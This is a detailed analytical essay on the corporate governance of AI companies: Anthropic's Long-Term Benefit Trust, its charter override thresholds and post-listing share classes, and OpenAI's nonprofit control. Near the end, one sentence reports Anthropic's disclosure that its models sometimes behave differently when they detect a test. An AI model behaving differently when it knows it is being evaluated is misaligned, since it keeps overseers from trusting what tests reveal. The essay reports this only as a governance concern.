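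Similar deals have followed, some much larger. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, describes Amazon's agreement to license technology from Adept AI and hire its co-founders, and Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and its hiring of the founder. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive license to its competitor Groq's chip designs and to hire many key employees, including the chief executive, according to a letter to Nvidia from US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026). In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay the AI company Poolside $6 billion to license its model-building software and hire 109 of its staff. A letter about the deal stated that it was not an acquisition, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026).

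The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine whether such deals were attempts to avoid merger review. LexisNexis reported that regulators had not undone any of them by then. Even if regulators start to, their aim will be to protect competition, so a buyer that doesn't threaten competition could still hire away the people a company's guardian was meant to oversee.

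### A checklist for reading a charter

- Does the guardian's protection name mergers, consolidations, conversions and asset transfers, or only amendments?
- Does it still apply if a merger pays the guardian off in cash or puts a new parent company on top?
- Does the guardian have a class vote, a right to consent, or both?
- If there is an override, could shareholders get the same result by another route with fewer votes?
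- Who can waive the protection, and when?
- Does the guardian elect a majority of the board, or a fixed number of directors that new seats could outnumber?
- How many shares can the board issue without a vote, and whose power to block an override would they dilute?
- Which contracts outside the charter does the guardian depend on, and who can change them?
- What would the guardian still control if most of the staff left?

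## Anthropic's trust and its amendment rules before the stock market listing

Since 2021, Anthropic has planned for a body to protect its mission. The documents for its first major funding round that year provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic then tested the design with outside lawyers and looked for members. When it closed its Series C funding round in May 2023, it created a new class of shares, Class T, and issued them to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It announced the trust that September, calling it an experiment that it was not yet ready to present as an example to others.

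### Purpose and powers

The trust has the same purpose as the company, and the wording of that purpose has changed once. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's charters and found that the purpose in the 2021 version was AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances this benefit against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people its conduct affects, so they cannot pursue safety without regard to those interests.

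Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to people who have no contract with the company. Customers and suppliers can negotiate their terms with a company, but members of the public harmed by its products cannot. Anthropic thought that AI might affect the public on an unusual scale before the law caught up. It expected the trustees to deal with extreme cases rather than ordinary commercial decisions, for instance by making sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first.

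The trustees cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Their main power is to elect and remove directors, but they also receive advance notice of certain major actions. Stein-Perlman (2024), who obtained the charter from the State of Delaware, reports in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that from July 2024 Anthropic had to give the trustees five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. The charter also requires notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong.

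A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions. If the charter gives the trust only notice, it can block them only through its directors, and five days is enough time to replace those directors only if the trustees already have candidates in mind.

The trustees need to know what is happening inside the company to use these powers well. A separate agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

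### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety; and the heads of three charities, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah became chair. Trustees elect their own successors.

The trust has often been short of members. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trustees took months to begin replacing them. By August 2026, Bahl and Robinson had also left. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had joined. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

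Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. They serve with Shah and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The trust had four trustees and one empty seat just before the listing.

Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors when it announced Bernanke's appointment, and noted that they hold no equity in the company. Cuéllar's move shows the limits of that safeguard, because a trustee who owns no shares may still hope for a job at Anthropic. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, but requiring former trustees to wait a year or two before working for Anthropic would remove the doubt.

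### From one director to a majority

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and under the charter this number would rise to two and then three. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post quoted the rule for the last step, which would come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and the trust gained the right to elect two directors in July 2024 and three in November 2024, about two and a half years before the 2027 date.

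The trust was slower to use these rights. Anthropic had expected it to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, a technology executive, until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined the board later. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". By then the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. The trust had gained the right to choose a majority about 17 months before it did so.

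Outsiders disagree about who the fourth director was. A LessWrong author who goes by loops concluded by elimination that it was Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, although Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced his appointment in February 2026. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, at first thought the same, but later decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. If Kingston is right, the trust's majority included one of the executives the board is supposed to oversee.

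On either count, the majority lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026, and the trust had not filled the seat by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has an extra vote to break ties unless he has a conflict of interest. He would presumably have a conflict if the board voted on his dismissal, but three votes would still not be a majority of six directors present. The trust could regain its majority at any time by filling its empty seat.

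Earlier versions of the charter limited the trust's directors in another way. For some matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, the board needed the support of either the director elected by preferred shareholders or 61% of all directors. (Preferred shares are the kind that venture investors usually buy.) The trust's directors could not have reached 61% alone even after the trust had filled all its seats, because three directors out of five make 60% and four out of seven make 57%. loops found that the charter of September 2026 no longer contained this rule, but thought that the unpublished agreement probably still gave the preferred shareholders' director some powers.

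### Three ways to amend the arrangement

Morley and colleagues described three ways to make changes that could materially alter the trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the shareholders agree on the change.
2. The trustees and the directors agree on it. This was possible only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the directors.
3. A supermajority of shareholders approves it, with or without the trustees' consent.

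The same procedures cover the charter, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company.

By this account, the second route closed in November 2024. Morley and colleagues don't explain why, but the likely reason is that trustees who can choose most of the directors can choose ones who will approve whatever the trustees want. Requiring the directors' agreement would no longer be much of a check on the trustees.

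The third route is the override, which does not need the trustees' agreement. Anthropic expected to make most changes with that agreement, but thought it rare to get such a novel design right on the first try. Morley and colleagues call the override a failsafe because it protects shareholders' interests even when the trustees themselves are the problem.

### The thresholds and what they govern

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said in 2023 how large the supermajority had to be. Stein-Perlman published the figures in June 2024. Shareholders can meet the requirement, which the charter calls the "Transfer Approval Threshold", with either separate approval in each of three groups of shares or a large majority of all the votes.

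| Shares counted | Needed before November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *By group (all three needed):* | | |
| Founders' voting common shares | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred shares | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred shares | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| *Or by total:* | | |
| All shares with general voting rights | At least 75% | At least 85% |

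These are percentages of all outstanding shares of each kind, not of the votes cast. The total excludes the trust's Class T shares and all non-voting preferred shares. Anthropic sold the Series A shares in 2021, raising $124 million from investors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent funder of work on AI risk. Giving those investors a separate say may protect the trust if they care more about its mission than later investors do. But their shares have gained enormously in value, which gives them a strong financial reason to oppose a trust that holds the company back.

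Anthropic had said that the required supermajorities would increase as the trust's power phased in, but under the charter they rose only once, a year after the phase-in ended. Shareholders could therefore still override the trust at the lower threshold during its first year with the right to choose a majority of directors. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's description "odd and misleading" if it referred to these thresholds, but acknowledged that it might refer to the Trust Agreement instead.

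The threshold applies to changes to the charter section that sets out the rights of the Class T shares and to the article on amendments. Because the amendments article is covered, an ordinary majority cannot lower the threshold first. Both kinds of change also need approval from at least 75% of the board, which is six directors on a full board of seven. Any two of the trust's four directors could therefore block an amendment.

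This strongly protects the trust's rights in the charter, but the rules for choosing trustees are in the Trust Agreement. Stein-Perlman found other protections in the charter that seemed designed to give the trust real independence, but did not claim to have the legal expertise to say whether they left any loopholes.

### Which coalitions could reach the threshold

Stein-Perlman tried to work out how many votes each investor held and concluded that there was not enough public information. For example, some Series C shares carry votes and others don't, and outsiders cannot tell which investors hold which kind. The figures below are therefore invented.

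Suppose Anthropic's shares carry 100 votes. The founders have 30, employees and other holders of common shares have 14, Series A investors have 16, and later investors with voting preferred shares have 40.

| Coalition in favor of a change | Votes | Enough before November 2025? | Enough from November 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 founder votes, 9 Series A, 21 later investors | 46 | Yes, by group | No |
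| 23 founder votes, 9 Series A, 30 later investors | 62 | Yes, by group | Yes, by group |
| Everyone except the founders | 70 | No | No |
| Everyone except Series A investors | 84 | Yes, by total | No |
| 18 founder votes and everyone else | 88 | Yes, by group or total | Yes, by total |

The first coalition shows how low the original threshold could be, because it has a bare majority in each of the three groups but holds fewer than half of the votes. Employees' votes don't matter if shareholders use the group method, because employees belong to none of the groups.

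On these figures, nobody can override the trust without help from the founders. From November 2025, founders with 16 votes can block an override, because the other 84 votes fall short of 85% and any founders on the other side hold less than half of the founders' shares. If the founders want to override the trust, they need only some of the investors to join them. The founders' veto depends on their stake, because if they held only 12 of the 100 votes, the others could reach 85% without them.

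According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders' shares carried no extra votes before the listing. Each sale of new voting shares to other people would therefore have reduced the founders' share of the vote.

Whether an override passes also depends on which investors can vote. Amazon, which had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024, and Google, another large investor, held no voting shares. Their stakes therefore didn't count as votes for a change or as part of the total, although critics worried that the two companies could supply most of the votes for an override.

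Suppose that Amazon and Google own 25 more shares in the example. These shares would make a difference only if they carried votes. With one vote each, they would raise the total to 125, and everyone except the founders would hold 95 votes, or 76%. Before November 2025, that would have been enough to override the trust without any founder votes. At the later threshold of 85%, the others would still need 12 founder votes instead of 15. With 20% of the total vote, Amazon and Google could also have protected the trust by blocking any attempt to reach 85%.

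Even without votes, both companies have leverage. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that contracts disclosed in October 2026 allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a trust-appointed board slowed Anthropic down to make it safer, the company could miss such a target and lose money as a result.

While Anthropic was private, an outsider would have struggled to buy enough votes for an override. Anthropic (2026) warned in February that its bylaws voided any share transfer the board had not approved, so directors chosen by the trust could vote against admitting a hostile buyer. They had no such control over existing shareholders who came to support an override.

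### Does the charter contain an override?

In October 2026, loops read the charter Anthropic had adopted the previous month and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust consented and several other classes approved by a supermajority. This seems to contradict Morley and colleagues, who described an override, and Stein-Perlman, who appeared to have found its thresholds.

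The accounts are probably compatible. Under the charter, shareholders must reach the threshold to change the trust's rights, but reaching it may not be enough. Stein-Perlman noticed this possibility in 2024. One provision seemed to prevent Anthropic from disempowering the holder of the Class T shares while those shares existed, and another seemed to keep them in existence until the trust chose to convert them. Stein-Perlman thought this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside as a likely misunderstanding.

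Delaware law makes it look more sensible, because an override has to avoid the class veto in Section 242, either through the terms of the Class T shares or through some other document. If loops is right that the charter contains no such terms, its threshold is an additional requirement that stops trustees from giving up or transferring their power without wide support from shareholders. This is useful if the trustees are weak or under pressure, but it gives shareholders no way to act without the trustees.

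That leaves the Trust Agreement, where loops presumed the override to be. A clause there could, for instance, let a supermajority of shareholders dissolve the trust, replace its trustees or instruct them to convert the Class T share. The charter would still require the trust's consent, but the shareholders would control the people who gave it. This explanation fits Morley and colleagues' account, which included the Trust Agreement among the documents that a supermajority of shareholders could amend.

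Anthropic might instead have removed an override from the charter between 2024 and 2026. That is less likely, because Stein-Perlman had found that the earlier version also appeared to require the trust's consent.

If the override is in the Trust Agreement, its threshold is probably the same 85%, or the matching set of group votes, since Morley and colleagues described a single set of procedures for all the documents. It is harder to guess whether the board must also approve. If the 75% board vote applies, two directors loyal to the trust can block the override. Otherwise, shareholders who reach the threshold can act without the board, and the trust's right to choose most of the directors does not protect it.

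### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the trust centers on the secrecy of the Trust Agreement. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the thresholds became public, Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic kept the terms private even though it knew outsiders could not judge the trust without them, so Stein-Perlman suspected that the terms were weak.

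Some of the worry has since eased. After learning more about Anthropic's share classes, Stein-Perlman tentatively judged the thresholds in the charter "super reasonable". Amazon and Google also turned out to hold no votes, which ruled out the most obvious coalition against the trust.

Stein-Perlman had also worried that the clause letting Anthropic and some long-standing shareholders enforce the Trust Agreement gave them a second way to control the trustees. An independent person then told Stein-Perlman that such a clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. Stein-Perlman welcomed this but had not verified it. Morley and colleagues likewise say that Delaware's purpose trust statute permits the clause.

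This reply is mostly convincing, because somebody has to enforce a purpose trust's terms, and a right to enforce them is different from a right to change them. But enforcement could still favor shareholders. The trustees' duties include balancing shareholders' financial interests against the mission, so shareholders could claim that a strict trustee had neglected those interests. Members of the public might want to complain about a lax trustee, but Morley and colleagues don't list them among the people who can enforce the agreement. How much this matters depends on how precisely the agreement defines the trustees' duties. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked whether the trustees had a positive duty to make sure that Anthropic was profitable, which could only be settled by reading the agreement.

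The charter refers to a second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party. This agreement might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways, as loops pointed out. It also defines who counts as a founder, so nobody can calculate the founders' part of the threshold exactly without it. Stein-Perlman had suggested, as a compromise, that a trusted outsider read the Trust Agreement under a confidentiality agreement and report any serious concerns. On October 22, 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement for the listing, Bilanz reported that the trust's rules were still undisclosed.

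A trust can also be weak because its trustees don't use their powers. The long delays and empty seats are some evidence of this, although the delays may also reflect a careful search. Kingston noted that Christiano and Matheny, whom Stein-Perlman considered the trust's two experts on AI safety, had left and that no similar experts had replaced them. Kingston thought the remaining trustees might represent concerns about foreign policy and the economy well, but that the danger of losing control of AI systems was less well represented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

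Trustees don't need to know how to evaluate a model if they can choose directors who will listen to people who do. Bernanke led a central bank through a financial crisis, and that experience may be better preparation for resisting pressure than technical knowledge. But trustees who cannot judge a technical warning may rely on the company's executives to explain it, the same people they would have to overrule in a serious dispute.

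The listing was about to change the distribution of votes used in these calculations. In September 2026, Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve a structure that would give its seven founders joint voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

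## Control of Anthropic since its stock market listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the sale had closed. Investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion.

The listing brought a new charter and a new division of power. Most published accounts of these changes rely on the preliminary prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 and could still amend before the sale. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published the day trading began, describes the same basic arrangement: the founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) appoints most of the directors.

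### Five classes of shares

The "general vote" in this table covers matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
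| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects most of the directors, with a condition on one seat | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes only on "certain limited matters" | None |

Amazon and Google still have no general votes, but any shares they sell to an unaffiliated buyer will usually become Class A shares. Such sales will spread the public's 49.9% across more shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of the company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

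### The founders' share

A company called the Founder LLC holds the Class F share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the LLC's first members as the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, along with Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan.

The share has no fixed number of votes. It carries as many as it needs to make up 50.1% of the total:

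Class F votes = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × Class A votes

With 10 billion Class A shares, the founders' share would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion, the founders' votes would rise to about 11.04 billion. New shares therefore no longer dilute the founders' vote, although they did before the listing.

The founders can also keep control while giving their wealth away. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. All seven have pledged to donate 80% of their stock, and they could donate 98% without losing the Class F votes. If their votes depended on their stakes, they would have a reason to delay donating. But once they had donated most of their stock, they would also bear little of the loss if they ran the company badly.

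A majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes. If there is no majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the share does not affect the result. For example, if Class A shareholders vote 60% to 40% in favor of a proposal, the Class F votes also split 60% to 40%. With seven founders, a yes-or-no question will always produce a majority unless someone abstains. A deadlock becomes more likely if the number of founders falls to six or four.

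The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If only three founders remained, two of them could decide how 50.1% of the votes were cast.

Investors bought Anthropic's Class A shares even though the company had warned in the prospectus that their owners would usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote. Fried and Reiter had expected future companies with guardians to offer investors an override, but this sale suggests that a company in high demand can raise a lot of money without offering one that investors could use on their own. Founder control has also become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one share class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

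### The seventh seat

The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, and Anthropic's prospectus describes it as "generally" giving the trust authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains the exception. The trust directly elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three in the general vote, which in practice lets the founders choose them. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay reports the founders will probably control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

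Stokel-Walker counts four directors whom the trust can appoint and remove. That is correct only if the committee agrees about the fourth.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the power to elect directors. The trust's power makes Anthropic such a company, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, a body that limits the trust's control over the board.

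A Delaware board normally appoints its own committees. If Anthropic's charter follows this practice, four directors could change the nominating committee's membership. The trust's three directors would need one more vote, and they could not be sure of getting it from a seventh director whom the existing committee had approved.

The same rule could produce an unusually independent director. Delaware directors normally stay on after their terms end until a successor takes over, so if the trust and the committee cannot agree on a replacement, the seventh director remains. Neither side can remove that person alone. If the trust and the founders disagreed, each would have to persuade a director acceptable to both. This may prevent extreme conduct by either side, but makes it harder for the trustees to act quickly against the founders' wishes.

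An empty seventh seat would probably favor the founders. If the listing charter kept the chief executive's tie-breaking vote, the committee could reject every candidate and leave Dario Amodei to settle 3–3 votes. The trust's directors would have one crude defense, which is to stay away from meetings. This would stop the board from acting if the company counts a quorum from all seven seats, because the other three directors would be too few.

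### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Before the listing, shareholders could meet the charter's threshold for changing the trust's rights with either 85% of all general votes or large enough majorities in each of three groups of shares. Two of those groups consisted of preferred shares, which are not among the five classes Anthropic now describes, so the group method cannot still exist in its old form.

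Mowshowitz concludes in a summary of the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He does not give a threshold or say whether the trustees or the board could block them. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus confirms only that Class E exists and that its votes are limited to certain matters, which the cover does not list.

Other accounts fit this conclusion but don't prove it. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic planned to give employees stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, presumably for ties between the founders and the trust. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections", which could mean only that employees can block changes to those protections. Both descriptions would fit a rule under which founders who want to change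 the trust's rights need the consent of either the trustees or the employees, but they would also fit a rule that requires the consent of all three groups, which would protect the trust and give nobody an override.

The exact wording matters because the trust could use its class vote to block an ordinary charter amendment. Founders and employees could overrule the trust only if the terms of the Class T share or the Trust Agreement gave them that power. loops thought Anthropic might publish the agreement during the listing. It is unclear from press coverage whether it did, because Ortutay and the Reuters reporters quote the prospectus on the trust's powers but not the agreement.

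The employees' voting threshold also matters. If the founders need only a simple majority of employee votes, 51 out of 100 are enough for an override. If they need 75%, any 26 employees out of 100 can block it. The result would also depend on whether the threshold applies to all employees or only to those who vote. If the board has to propose the change first, the seventh director could decide whether employees vote.

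If Mowshowitz is right, an override no longer depends on outside investors. That makes the trust safer from people who only want higher returns, but more exposed to the people it oversees. The founders include the chief executive and the president, so any serious dispute about how Anthropic is run would probably involve them directly. Under the old rules, the founders needed the support of at least some investors to override the trust, but now they would need the support of employees instead.

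Employees are in some ways well placed to judge such a dispute. They know more about the company's models than most investors do, and some would see evidence of danger before the public did. Those who joined Anthropic because of its mission may be reluctant to weaken the trust. But the founders lead the company that hires, promotes and dismisses employees, who might not vote freely unless the ballot were secret. Class E shares carry no financial rights, but employees who also own ordinary shares would gain from a profitable release that the trust's directors opposed. At OpenAI in 2023, employees revolted after the board dismissed the chief executive, although they had no formal vote.

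### Three decisions under the new rules

The table below applies Delaware's default voting rules to Anthropic's new board and share classes, assuming all seven directors attend. The charter may contain other vetoes.

| Decision | Who must agree | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Four directors, for example the trust's three and the seventh | The three directors the founders elect, if the seventh joins them |
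| Sell the company through a merger | Four directors, then a majority of the general vote | The founders alone, or the trust's three directors if the seventh joins them |
| End the trust without its consent | Founders and employees, if Mowshowitz is right | The founders, or enough employees; possibly the board |

Shareholders would have no direct vote on Dario Amodei's dismissal. The trust's three directors could not dismiss him on their own, even if he stayed out of the meeting. Under the earlier charter, the trust could form a majority by itself. It now needs the cooperation of a director whom the founders' allies may have approved.

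Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would not end the founders' power either. Even if he had to leave the Founder LLC, its remaining members, at least six, could use the Class F votes to elect him to one of the three board seats they control. The trust's choice as his successor would then report to a board that included him.

The founders' 50.1% is enough to approve the merger agreement in a sale, and nobody can approve it without them. The trust has no general vote, so unless the charter gives it a separate say on mergers, it can only stop a sale through the board. The trust's three directors would be outvoted if the seventh director sided with the founders. The earlier charter required Anthropic to warn the trustees before a transfer of most of the voting power, but that warning is less useful when the trust cannot replace the director with the deciding vote.

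Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have some legal support for refusing a high price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, cites *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026). In that case, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in July 2026 that PBC directors "must balance" shareholders' financial interests with those of others. By contrast, Gadinis told Ortutay that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought him unfit to run the site. The PBC ruling helps directors who want to reject a harmful buyer, but it does not help the trust much if four directors have weighed the same interests and want to sell.

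A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote. The bidder could win that vote if the founders were deadlocked, because the Class F votes would then follow the Class A votes, but still could not remove the trust's three directors.

Founders who wanted to loosen the mission might not need to end the trust. A public benefit corporation can now give up that status with the approval of a simple majority of its outstanding voting shares, so unless Anthropic's charter requires more, the founders could supply all the shareholder votes needed. The board would still have to propose the change, but the founders' three directors could do that over the objections of the trust's directors if the seventh director joined them.

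### Anthropic's reasons and outside assessments

Anthropic describes its founders in the prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Two people familiar with the plans had told The Information in August that the founders' extra votes were meant to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The prospectus gives a similar reason for the trust's arrangements, which Anthropic designed to limit the trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance. Anthropic also says its plans for the possible end of the Class T share would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

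There is some evidence that the founders will make sacrifices for safety, which supports the case for trusting them. Their letter to investors describes holding back the company's most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, at the cost of "substantial revenue", though the letter is part of a sales document. Mowshowitz read the same filing and thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company, playing down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make such sacrifices.

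The design is open to objection even if the founders are good stewards, because a guardian is most useful when the people running a company are wrong, and these rules make the trust weakest in a dispute with them. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". Anthropic could reply that the trust was never meant to manage the company. According to Popular AI, the trustees expressly have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus, and can act only by giving advice and choosing directors. That reply would address complaints that the trust cannot decide on each product, but not the concern that it may be unable to form a majority in an emergency.

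It is also unclear who would decide in such an emergency. Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. The board could use its general authority over the company to intervene, but only if it learned of the danger in time. In October, the members of its safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and probably Liddell too, so the trust has a useful source of information even if it lacks a fourth vote.

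Gadinis sees the flow of information as the main weakness. He argues that Anthropic's governance can protect the company's promise to act responsibly, but that fulfilling the promise also requires the company to find and disclose its own failures. Anthropic warned investors that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, that it does not monitor every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Trustees and directors cannot use their votes to solve a problem they don't know about. Gadinis expects the listing to help, because a public company has to disclose more and answer questions from many investors.

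Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described a different problem to Ortutay. Public benefit is harder to measure than profit, and people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe that whatever they are building is good for humanity. An override by founders and employees would offer little protection against that error, because both groups work in the same place and hear many of the same arguments. Outside trustees are more likely to notice it, if founders and employees cannot remove them for saying so.

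Directors chosen by a trust are harder for shareholders to remove, and Gadinis also describes an argument that they could comfortably withstand a fall in the share price. But although investors have lost most of their legal power over Anthropic, they can still put pressure on it by refusing to buy new shares. Anthropic has commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, and had $131 billion on hand before the listing. It will need large revenues or more outside money to meet those commitments.

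### After the founders

When the Class F share lapses, Class A shareholders will have the whole general vote and will be able to elect the directors whom the founders now choose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The trust would still elect three directors without anyone's consent, but its control over a fourth seat would depend on who controlled the nominating committee by then.

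According to KSL, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, and each director will serve for three years. While the trust exists, this will add little to its protection, because shareholders cannot vote out the trust's directors. The division would matter more if both the trust and the Class T share were gone. Anthropic's arrangements would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. An investor with most of the votes would normally have to win two annual elections to replace a majority of the board, because only two or three of the seven seats would come up each year.

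## Nonprofit control in OpenAI's documents, 2019 to 2026

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, before the company it controls existed. The nonprofit's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. It relied on donations until its directors decided that donations would never pay for the research they planned.

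### The structure of 2019

In 2019 the directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary, according to Fried and Reiter. Investors and employees could receive profits only up to a set multiple of what they had put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI did not fully disclose the multiples. With a cap of 100 times, for example, a $10 million investment could have returned at most $1 billion.

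Investors' returns were capped, and the nonprofit's control of the subsidiary limited their power over decisions. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors' only obligation appears to have been to carry out the mission. The notice that advised investors to think of their money as a donation also stated that they might lose all of it and that the subsidiary's duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

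Investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. Its charter made the directors its only members, so they alone elected and removed one another. By default, Delaware law also let a majority of them amend the charter. Requiring the members' approval would have added no check, because the members and the directors were the same people. The subsidiary's governing agreement was private.

The main outside check came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervised the nonprofit as a charity because it was incorporated in Delaware and operated mainly in California.

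### From the plan of December 2024 to the agreement of October 2025

A year after the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and then took him back, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Under the plan it announced in December 2024, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold a large minority of the shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The plan would also remove the profit cap. Fried and Reiter trace the plan partly to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

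This plan needed no override, because the guardian's own directors could agree to it. The resistance came from outside, where Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and campaigners argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's mission was to make sure AGI benefited everyone, not to build it, and that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the public.

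OpenAI changed course on May 5, 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It still intended to remove the profit cap. Ten days later, its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused another group of critics of "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and argued that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's structure.

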